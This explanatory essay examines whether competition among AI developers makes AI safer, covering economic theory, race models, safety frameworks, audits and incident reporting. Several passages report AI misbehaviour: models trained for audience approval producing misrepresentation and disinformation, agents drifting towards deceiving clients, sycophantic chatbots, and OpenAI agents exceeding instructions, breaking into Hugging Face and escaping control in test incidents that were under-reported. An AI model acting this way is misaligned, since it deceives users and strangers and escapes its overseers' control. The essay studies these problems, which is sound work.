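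The paper's example is a doctor who uses AI assistants backed by rival drug companies. One company's gain from a prescription is another's loss, so the biases cancel if every relevant company has an assistant. Even then, no company gains when the doctor recommends exercise instead of a drug, so some bias towards prescribing would remain.

Developers might also all aim at the user's interests but err in different directions, in which case the average of many models would be close to what she wants. By the paper's formula, for a choice among ten actions in ten possible situations, 415 models are enough to be 95 per cent sure that the average is within 0.1 of her score. This bound is cautious, and far fewer may be enough. The errors must be independent, though, because averaging does not remove an error that every developer shares.

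The theorem also depends on assumptions about the user. In the version with the fewest other assumptions, she tries every model, works out which serves her best on average, and then uses only that one. In another version, she consults all the models before each decision and combines their answers. In this version she can choose somewhat erratically, as long as she reports her beliefs honestly and draws sound conclusions from the answers.

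Consulting several models isn't enough if their developers ignore one another. In Collina and colleagues' illustration, two-thirds of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who thinks he is the judge's only source of information calls every defendant guilty, because the judge would convict on the odds alone. A defence lawyer who thinks he is the only source calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones, the most he can include before the judge stops believing him. The judge listens to both and gets two-thirds of her verdicts right, no better than if she had convicted everyone. If each lawyer took the other into account, she would get them all right.

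### What the experiments tested

The experiments mostly test whether a good mix exists. In one, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini a prompt describing an ordinary person and used its judgments of 1,000 moral scenarios as a stand-in for the user's views. They then had another model reword the prompt 100 times to create 100 imperfect advisers. The best weighted mix of the advisers had about 52 per cent less error than the best single one. In a similar test that used real people's average film ratings as the user's views, the mix had 71 to 75 per cent less error, depending on how the researchers restricted the weights.

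In the moral test, the same underlying model played both the user and the advisers, which makes the result less impressive. In the film test, the plain average of all 100 advisers did worse than the best single adviser. Independent errors would largely have cancelled in an average that size, so the advisers probably shared some errors. A test with opinion polls compared individual Americans with nine language models and also found that mixes of models fitted better than any single model.

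A separate simulation modeled competition itself, with at most six developers and a few possible situations. The user never did worse than the theorem guaranteed and often did better, and in most cases adding a second developer helped considerably. But the computer found the best model for her each time, which real users find hard to do.

### Users who disagree

A developer usually serves millions of people who want different things. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) find that rivalry's ability to serve them all depends on whether developers can treat each user differently.

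Suppose Ann and Ben run rival shops and would both profit from a fact that two developers know. Developer 1 has invested in Ann's shop. It gains one point if Ann learns the fact and three points if Ben doesn't. Developer 2 has invested in Ben's shop and has the opposite preferences. If each developer must offer the same model to everybody, a model that tells Ann the fact also tells Ben. Revealing the fact would earn a developer one point instead of three, so neither model reveals it and neither shopkeeper learns it.

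If the models can recognize their users, Developer 1 gains a point by telling Ann the fact, whatever its rival does, and Developer 2 gains a point by telling Ben. Both shopkeepers learn the fact, and each developer ends up with one point instead of three. Collina and colleagues compare this with an older finding that competing firms drive one another's profits down when they can set a separate price for each customer.

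Personalization also preserves the guarantee for existing users when a newcomer's interests match no developer's. If everyone shares one model, that newcomer can break the guarantee for all of them, because a developer that wants to keep her uninformed has to keep everyone uninformed. Shared models can still serve everyone under the stricter condition that each developer's interests are a mix of its users' interests.

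One test used opinion polls, with demographic groups as users and language models as developers. The error in fitting the stricter condition was 30 to 40 per cent larger than for the looser one. Some groups were harder to serve under either condition. Among political groups, very conservative people had the worst fit.

A personalized model can inform a user, but it can also exploit her. Earlier work on a single adviser with many listeners found that private messages let the adviser take advantage of each listener separately. In the theory, competition prevents this because a user who gets poor advice switches to a developer that offers better advice. But if she can't tell that the advice is poor, knowing her better may only make a developer better at flattering her.

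### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) study what happens when developers compete directly for people's approval. The title refers to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the god Moloch to represent competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value.

They trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each message. GPT-4o mini played twenty people with different life stories, who explained their reactions and chose between the versions. Training then made the model more likely to write the kind of message that won. The table gives the results for one training method, which also taught the model to predict what the audience would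 say. Another AI model, GPT-4o, counted the misbehaviour. An untrained model competing with itself would win half of its contests.

| Setting | Contests won after training (Qwen, Llama) | Misbehaviour | Share of Qwen's messages, before and after | Share of Llama's messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.5%, 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | 53.0%, 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
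| Elections | 53.0%, 54.9% | Populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | 57.5%, 52.4% | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | 57.5%, 52.4% | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Misbehaviour rose in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models were instructed to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and another changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation for Qwen, from 1.7 to 4.8 posts in a hundred. Most of the other increases were under two messages in a hundred, but even an increase that small would mean many more false messages from a company that sends millions.

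The results don't show that the false claims won the contests. Qwen barely improved at selling but misrepresented products about 40 per cent more often, and Llama won more social media contests while spreading less disinformation.

The simulated audience is a more serious limitation. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with people described only by age, income and similar facts, the trained models again won more contests. Populist language and misrepresentation also rose again, but on average election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So the increase in persuasiveness is better established than the increase in misconduct.

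Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales text, in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They never received the products, so they had no chance to discover that, for example, a watch case described as silicone was made of something else.

Other simulations have produced similar results. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents that compete for contracts and revise their own strategies drift towards deceiving clients without being told to. The paper acknowledges that its bidding game may not capture the effect of long-term reputation.

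### Why the results are compatible

The two lines of research differ in what the audience judges. Collina and colleagues' user chooses a model by how well her decisions turn out, so a developer can win her only by improving those decisions. El and Zou's audience chooses a message by how it reads, so a message that reads well is enough to win. If the homeowners had compared two sales pitches and never learned which system suited them, the boiler adviser could have won them with a better slogan. This corresponds to the r = 0 case in the earlier example of the flattering assistant, in which the user never learns the truth before her next choice.

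*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines users who fall between these extremes. In its model, a software agent collects recommendations from competing platforms that can each exaggerate. If the agent takes the claims at face value, one stable outcome is that every platform claims its product is perfect. The agent then chooses at random, so comparing more platforms doesn't improve the user's choice.

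An agent that remembers how far each platform has exaggerated in the past can correct for it, but it learns only about products the user has tried. The number of tries needed grows in proportion to the number of platforms. Suppose a user's usual platform is worth 0.6 to her, one new platform is worth 1, 18 others are worth nothing, and all 20 claim to be perfect. Zheng and colleagues' result implies that she averages at most 0.16 over the first ten tries, far less than the 0.6 she would have had by staying where she was. With enough tries she comes out ahead. In their simulation with Amazon product data, keeping such records helped, but users still did worse on average than if they had stayed on their original platform.

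### Which assumption fits today's assistants?

Some biases in today's assistants differ from one provider to the next. Google and Microsoft each have a reason to steer users towards their own services. An assistant that carries advertising may favour its advertisers, but its rivals have other advertisers or none. Somebody who compares a few assistants' laptop recommendations therefore has a fair chance of spotting the slant, and many people already use more than one assistant.

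Developers also share an interest in having users approve of their assistants and keep using AI. If a user asks whether she should talk to a friend instead of a chatbot, no developer gains if she stops using chatbots altogether. Any mix of the developers' interests is therefore biased in the same direction, as it was when heat-pump makers sponsored both advisers. Conlon and Schwardmann's own chatbot mostly argued for what the user already thought, and the 54 models they compared with it were on average about as sycophantic. Developers also learn from similar approval signals, and the leading models on Arena have been converging, so competition may itself be reducing the differences that the theory relies on.

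Models from different providers share mistakes as well as motives. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the three are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the squared error by only about 15 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on one set of tests and 60 per cent on another, and that more accurate models agreed more. A shared mistake doesn't imply a shared motive, since even a perfectly loyal model could make it. But shared mistakes weaken the user's main defence, because she may take agreement between assistants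 as confirmation.

Users fit the optimistic assumption better than El and Zou's audience does, at least for some decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants tended to ask for a chatbot's help on the tasks where they later found it most useful. The chatbot also drew people further from their initial leanings if they used AI at least weekly, so experience doesn't seem to make people easier to sway. But in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, most people discussing personal matters chose the sycophantic chatbot. The minority who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective, so a developer could attract some customers by disagreeing with them.

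Rivalry between developers is most likely to help users with purchases and other decisions where they see the results and the companies' interests differ, and least likely to help with personal advice.

Even where the theory applies, it guarantees only that users get what they want, and some may want help with fraud. If every developer would rather refuse, that shared preference protects the victims. But if even one developer is willing to help, the theory's condition is met for the fraudster, and competition works as well for him as for any other user.

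## Does the market favour safer developers or more capable ones?

Even if the threat of losing customers changed no company's conduct, customers could make the AI industry safer through selection, by giving more of their business to developers that are already careful. They could also unintentionally make it more dangerous by helping careless developers grow faster than careful ones.

### How a market changes its average firm

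*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argues that managers face too much uncertainty to know which decisions will earn the most, but the market still selects among firms because profitable ones survive and those that lose money disappear. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so everyone on the other roads runs out of fuel. If the stations move to another road, the pattern of travel changes, although no traveller has changed course.

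Asking managers about their decisions can miss the effect of competition on which firms survive. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully says that he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that use fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than other firms, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine. Similarly, every AI company could truthfully say that competition hadn't changed its safety standards, while competition was lowering the standard that the average customer gets.

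George Price, an American scientist who worked on evolution, published a formula for this kind of change in 1970. It applies equally well to firms. If no firm changes its own behaviour,

change in average safety = covariance of growth and safety ÷ average growth.

Growth here means the factor by which a firm's customer numbers multiply, and the average weights each firm by its number of customers. The covariance is positive if safer firms tend to grow faster and negative if they tend to grow more slowly.

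In an invented example, two firms have the same number of customers. The careful one scores 80 out of 100 for safety and the other scores 60, so the average is 70. Each quarter, the careful firm's number of customers stays the same and the other's grows by 5 per cent. In the first quarter, the covariance between safety and the growth factor is −0.25 and the average growth factor is 1.025, so average safety, weighted by customers, falls by about 0.24 points. The table shows what happens if this continues, and what happens if the careful firm grows instead.

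| Firm that grows 5% faster each quarter | Careful firm's share after 8 quarters | Average safety after 8 quarters | Careful firm's share after 20 quarters | Average safety after 20 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The less careful one | 40% | 68.1 | 27% | 65.5 |
| The careful one | 60% | 71.9 | 73% | 74.5 |

Selection here is slow enough that if both firms raised their own scores by 2 points over the two years, they would cancel the whole loss in the first row. A market can therefore favour careless firms while the industry becomes more careful. A longer version of Price's formula adds a second term for changes within firms.

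Under the formula, average safety can rise even if safety doesn't cause growth. If the careful firm happens to write the best software for programmers, it will grow and average safety will rise, even if no customer has thought about safety. But the average will fall again as soon as a less careful firm has the better product.

Firms also copy one another. Alchian thought they would imitate whatever successful firms seemed to have in common, since nobody can be sure what caused the success. Rivals may therefore copy whatever the leading AI developer is known for, whether that is caution or releasing models early, along with its pricing and product design.

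### A race that rewards cutting corners

The best-known argument that careless developers will win is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s. If it fails, it causes a disaster and every team gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") measures how much a team minds losing.

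Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety a little, it gains a better chance of winning, which matters more the higher e is. It also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The two effects balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. Now suppose that every team knows every team's capability. The most capable team always wins, but it can only be as careful as its lead allows. Its safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where μ is 1, so that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible difference in skill.

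| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows the teams' capabilities | Chance of disaster if everybody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Fewer teams and less enmity between them make the race safer. So does a higher μ, because a team then gains relatively little by taking risks. More information makes the race more dangerous, a result the paper describes as surprising. Public leaderboards give AI companies roughly this kind of information, and the gaps at the top have been shrinking. Having more competitors also increases the danger in other models. Gan cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms moves its resources towards speed.

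In the 2013 model, nobody buys anything until the race is over, so no company can lose sales by being careless. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds customers. Developers share a market in each round in proportion to their speed, and careless ones move faster. With some probability, customers find out that a developer was careless and refuse its product, so it earns nothing for that round.

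Suppose the market is worth 100 a round, taking care costs 10, and a careless developer moves twice as fast. Against a careful rival, a careful developer earns half the market minus its costs, or 40. A careless one earns about 67, or nothing if customers find out. Care therefore pays only if the chance of discovery is at least 40 per cent in every round. This is far higher than the 5.6 per cent in the earlier example of a firm protecting its reputation, because here customers forget the offence by the next round. A large prize for finishing first would raise the figure further. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a similar race in which careless developers may suffer an accident that wipes out their earnings, which would lower the figure.

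*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about rival countries, disputes that racing is rational. It argues that racing increases the danger to the racer as well, may bring smaller rewards than people think, and provokes the other side to race. This challenges the usual case for racing, which describes a prisoner's dilemma where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The objection is strongest when the danger is large. Fudenberg and Koh similarly concluded that restraint among firms is stable only if the shared risk is high enough.

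People may not weigh the danger this way, however. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and paid more at once, but it built up a private risk of losing, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The data didn't support the prediction that the size of this risk would matter. Early habits, the other player's choices and the fear of falling behind explained the unsafe choices better. A boycott is also a private risk to a careless developer, so if executives resemble these participants, they may worry less about a boycott than about a rival's lead. But executives have boards, lawyers and much more time to think than people playing a simple game.

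Many specialists consider the AI race a serious risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in three rounds between September and November 2025, showing them one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The experts rated competitive dynamics, meaning a race among developers or states that leads to the release of unsafe systems, at 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they put the chance of such a race causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, at 16.6 per cent.

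The experts thought practical, cost-effective efforts by governments and companies to reduce the risks would cut this chance to about 7 per cent. That is a drop of more than half, compared with a little over two fifths for dangerous capabilities, so they seem to consider racing unusually fixable. The figures are probably too high. Experts rated only the risks they specialized in, people who answer surveys about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give higher odds of disaster than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues note that a developer that slows down bears the cost alone, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

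### When care becomes a selling point

Anthropic has long argued that competition can favour safer developers. When it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it hoped that other developers would adopt similar rules and start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to solve safety problems. If one company makes its safety visible and customers value that, its rivals have to match it or lose business.

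Customers can push developers towards safety under the right conditions. Suppose two developers each have a million customers and earn $8 from each. A safeguard would cost $1 per customer, and a fifth of customers would switch developers to get it. The first developer to adopt it would earn $7 from each of 1.2 million customers, raising its profit from $8 million to $8.4 million. Its rival's profit would fall to $6.4 million, so the rival would gain by adopting the safeguard too. Both would then be safer, and each would earn $7 million, $1 million less than before.

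If only a tenth of customers would switch developers, the first developer would earn $7.7 million with the safeguard, less than without it, so it wouldn't adopt it. Adoption becomes worthwhile when about 14 per cent would switch. In the earlier example of misconduct, only 2 per cent of customers left. Even when both developers adopt the safeguard, each would be better off if both dropped it, so they have a shared interest in lowering standards.

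The early history fits Anthropic's hope. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had asked companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised at the next summit, in Seoul, to publish such frameworks. There is little sign that customers chose one developer over another because of a framework. Governments, employees and the companies' own beliefs probably mattered more than customers did.

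Since then companies have also copied one another's retreats, including from their promises to pause unilaterally.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some of the frameworks explicitly let a company lower its standards in response to a rival's behaviour. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a similar exception, on the reasoning that Anthropic would add little to the danger if a rival had already created most of it.

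These passages may not last. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) kept the Preparedness Framework in place alongside new rules written partly for European law. But by August OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The reasoning behind the exceptions is sound for a single company but not when the whole industry follows it. Suppose that a careless release creates a 1 per cent yearly risk of a serious attack, and that each further release without safeguards adds 0.2 points. Every other company can truthfully say that its own release adds little risk, but if five of them relax their safeguards, the risk doubles. The exceptions also let the least careful developer influence everybody else's standards, much as the second team does in the race model. However, it is better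 for a company that expects to relax its rules under pressure to say so in advance, because customers and governments can then hold it to the conditions.

### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI slowed down in the second half of 2026, which is hard to explain with the race model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the change. The company's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and there were early signs that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company calls critical. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, shifted resources towards safety.

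OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. By November, OpenAI was saying in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

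This is evidence against the bleakest version of the race, in which a company always releases as soon as it can, but it is weaker evidence that customers reward caution. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, so OpenAI had others to impress besides its customers. The fault was also partly one that customers would have noticed, since an agent that exceeds its instructions can damage its user's systems. The delay was short, as a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

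OpenAI also had less to lose than usual by postponing a product that would attract more customers, because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Earlier in September, heavy use of the previous Astra model had left it so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

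Its annualized revenue then hardly changed in October and November. Caution may have held revenue back, but the shortage of computing power or competition from Anthropic could explain this just as well.

OpenAI's executives evidently don't think the market will pay for restraint. In September, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival developers, though an agreement looked difficult. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* praised commercial competition for driving progress and giving people choice, but called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked at each successive threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can fall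 behind, and said that its own pause had hurt its competitive position.

Anthropic was asking for mandatory checks at about the same time. If either company had expected careful developers to win customers from careless ones, it would have had less need for a rule binding its rivals. Both may also have other motives, since smaller competitors may find strict requirements harder to meet.

### Why Anthropic grew

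Anthropic is the best evidence for a race to the top. It received the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, and its revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled over the year to that quarter, which is about 30 per cent a quarter if it grew steadily. In Price's formula, this is a positive covariance between safety and growth.

Safety and commercial success may have gone together by accident at Anthropic, because paying customers tend to choose the strongest model, and Claude was especially popular with programmers. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon brought in many new users, but consumers supply only a small part of its revenue.

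Safety work may still have helped developers win customers indirectly, by making their models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that turned raw language models into usable assistants, came partly from researchers who were trying to make AI do what people want. A reputation for caution may also attract researchers, who then improve the developer's models.

The difference between the two companies' grades is also small, so a shift of revenue from one to the other hardly changes the average. The pattern disappears lower down the index. Grok gained American users although its developer, xAI, got an F. Chinese open models are widely downloaded, although their developers got between D− and F and earn very little money from the downloads. The market could therefore favour careful developers when measured by revenue and careless ones when measured by use.

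Alchian would have warned against reading much into one success. He borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair tosses once a second for eight hours a day, and stops when the two players are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and the players who had been ahead all that time would have been ahead entirely by luck. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and they have competed for only a few years.

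### Garages, rating agencies and airlines

The longer record of older industries shows that competition can reward laxity when customers want it. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. Drivers want their cars to pass, but the pollution affects everybody. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The state limited what garages could charge, so they had little scope to compete on price but could attract drivers by being lenient. Competing garages aren't located at random, so competition may not explain all of the difference in pass rates, but the loss of failed customers is what one would expect if drivers were shopping for a pass.

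Credit ratings are similar, because the company that issues a bond usually pays for the rating that investors rely on. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the rise of a third agency, Fitch, which grew faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch grew, the two established agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, gave higher ratings, typically by less than one notch (the step from A to A+, for example). Their ratings also predicted defaults less accurately and matched bond yields less closely. Bae, Kang and Wang later disputed the cause, arguing that other differences between industries explained both Fitch's growth and the higher ratings. The emissions study is therefore stronger evidence.

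Airline passengers punish crashes only weakly, even though their own safety is at stake. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) found that an airline's shares lost about 1 per cent of their value on average after a fatal accident, far less than the accident cost society. Demand for the airline's flights barely responded before the United States deregulated fares and routes in 1978, and the evidence of a response afterwards was weak. Mitchell and Maloney (1989) found that investors marked down airlines whose own mistakes caused a crash, but not those that weren't to blame.

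Yet more competition didn't make flying more dangerous. The rate of fatal accidents kept falling after the US deregulated its airlines in 1978. Passengers don't want lax maintenance, so an airline can't win business by advertising it. Airlines could still have saved money by cutting maintenance secretly, but deregulation applied only to fares and routes. Federal inspectors still checked safety, and pilots still had their own lives at stake.

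### Safety that customers feel

AI companies are like the airline because customers want answers they can rely on, and like the garage because some customers want help that would harm other people. The table sorts a few safeguards by who gains from them and what customers notice.

| Safeguard | Who gains most | What the customer notices | Likely effect on sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false statements | The customer | Better answers, where she can check them | Raises them |
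| Keeping conversations private | The customer | Little, unless there is a breach | Raises them among businesses, less among individuals |
| Agents that stay within their instructions | The customer and strangers | Fewer deleted files, but perhaps more interruptions | Either way |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | Strangers | Mostly wrongful refusals | Lowers them |
| Longer testing for catastrophic abilities | Everybody, including customers | A later release | Lowers them |

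Market pressure affects how a company divides its safety budget as well as how large the budget is. An AI company can expect to gain customers by moving ten researchers from testing for catastrophic abilities to reducing false statements, even though its total safety spending stays the same. The developers' complaints about wrongful refusals in June 2026 also pushed companies toward fixing problems that customers notice.

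Customers who choose more reliable assistants could still benefit strangers if the developers of those assistants also tended to guard better against attacks. However, Grok's good behaviour in Arena's Alignment Index despite xAI's poor precautions suggests that the link is weak.

Customer pressure has the best chance of making AI safer in the case of agents, because the same flaw can hurt both customers and outsiders. An agent that ignores its limits might delete a customer's files or break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July. Customers who insist on obedient agents give OpenAI a reason to fix the underlying flaw. But a developer could satisfy its customers by making agents behave well only in the products it sells, and the July break-in happened during a test inside OpenAI, where no customer was watching. OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its models that involves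 tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

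## What can work where customers cannot judge?

Customers can't judge some of an AI company's most important decisions, such as how long to test a model for dangerous abilities. Maskin and Tirole asked who should make similar decisions in government: the public, an official who has to win re-election, or an official whom voters can't remove, such as a judge appointed for life. They concluded that the official whom voters can't remove does best when the public is poorly informed, information is hard to acquire and the results of a decision appear slowly. The decision about how long to test an AI model meets all three conditions.

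### Officials who don't need to be popular

In an invented example based on their model, officials always know which of two actions is better for the public, while public opinion is right 60 per cent of the time. Some officials share the public's interests and the rest want the opposite. Each official makes one decision before an election and one after it, and cares more about staying in office than about getting her way on a single decision. The table gives the share of decisions that are best for the public.

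| Who decides | If 80% of officials share the public's interests | If 52% do |
|---|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 60% | 60% |
| An official whom voters can't remove | 80% | 52% |
| An elected official, when voters never learn the results in time | 70% | 56% |
| An elected official, when voters almost always do | 90% | 76% |

If voters can't see an elected official's results, she follows public opinion before the election and her own preferences after it. Either an irremovable official or the public deciding for itself always does better. An irremovable official follows her own preferences, so she does well if she probably shares the public's interests. If her preferences are about as likely to be bad as good, the public should decide for itself.

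For this reason Maskin and Tirole would give unelected officials less discretion than elected ones. The US Supreme Court, for example, can rule only on cases that people bring to it. Maskin and Tirole would also leave the most important decisions to elected officials, because a politician who wants to be remembered for making the right decision is less tempted to choose whatever wins votes. Whether to allow AI that might escape human control may be one of those decisions.

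Elections seem to change what officials do. Maskin and Tirole cite research showing that electricity is cheaper in US states that elect their regulators than in states that appoint them. That could mean elected regulators serve customers better, or that they keep bills low by neglecting the power lines.

A regulator with a fixed term would be an irremovable official in this sense, and company founders whom investors can't outvote are partly irremovable too. Gersen and Stephenson mention the usual objection that unelected officials shouldn't make consequential policy. That objection applies more strongly to founders, since no voter or legislature appointed them.

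The arrangement in the last row of the table does better in both columns than the official who cannot be removed, so it makes sense to improve what people can see before taking decisions away from them.

### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

An outside auditor can inspect what customers can't. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord combines internal controls on models with outside evaluations and a board committee to review progress. President Trump called the accord "morally binding," but the White House announced no means of enforcement.

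The Accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines the companies accepted in December. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may start a month before the standards exist, and each company seems free to write its own standards.

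The main objection, from Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, is that the Accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might audit controls it helped to design, or agree to leave the largest risks out of its review, and customers might mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for firms that sell audits and could gain from rules that exclude cheaper rivals, but the problem they describe is real. Credit-rating agencies, which are also paid by the clients they rate, seem to have given more generous ratings as competition grew.

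How strongly an auditor feels this pressure depends on how much it needs the client. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year in profit from an AI company and $20 million from everyone else. If it reports a serious fault, there is an even chance that the company will replace it, so reporting costs it $1 million on average. If it hides the fault and the public finds out, it loses all $22 million. Over one year, hiding the fault pays only if the chance of exposure is below about 4.5 per cent. If the AI company supplied half of the $22 million, that threshold would rise to 25 per cent. Only six companies have signed the Accord, so a specialist in frontier AI might depend on one or two of them. A large accounting firm would depend on them less, but may understand the models less well.

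Changing who chooses and pays the auditor can help. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally picked and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. The Accord has no such arrangement. Auditing a model is also harder than measuring pollution, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

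OpenAI has voluntarily proposed audits, in a plan for federal rules that also covers government purchasing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the plan's most important requirements, including the audits, depend on earlier steps that the plan doesn't spell out. For instance, an auditor can't certify that a company meets a standard nobody has written. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can replicate, which is a reason to have government specialists do some of the testing.

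An audit also has to be seen outside the company, because a report that stays inside can't affect sales. Maskin and Tirole point out that measuring someone's performance better is useful only if that person can lose something as a result.

### Reporting failures and asking users later

Governments can also require companies to report their own failures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for the most powerful models. It is too early to say whether either law has made companies more careful.

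The obvious weakness is that companies decide what to count. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Companies also can't report what they fail to notice. OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face that its agents had attacked the company.

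Reporting failures can make the more careful company look worse. Suppose one developer has 20 failures a year and catches 18 of them, while another has 60 and catches 6. If both report everything they catch, the first appears three times as dangerous. Customers also need to know how hard each company looked for failures, and an auditor could tell them.

Companies can also improve feedback by asking users about an answer weeks later, once they have seen how the advice turned out. OpenAI promised something like this after the April 2025 update. In the earlier example of the flattering assistant, honesty was the better strategy once users had at least a one in three chance of learning the truth before they judged. A delay raises that chance for a question about a tax bill, but it may do little for a question about a friendship, since users in the three-week experiment still found the sycophantic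 chatbot more helpful at the end.

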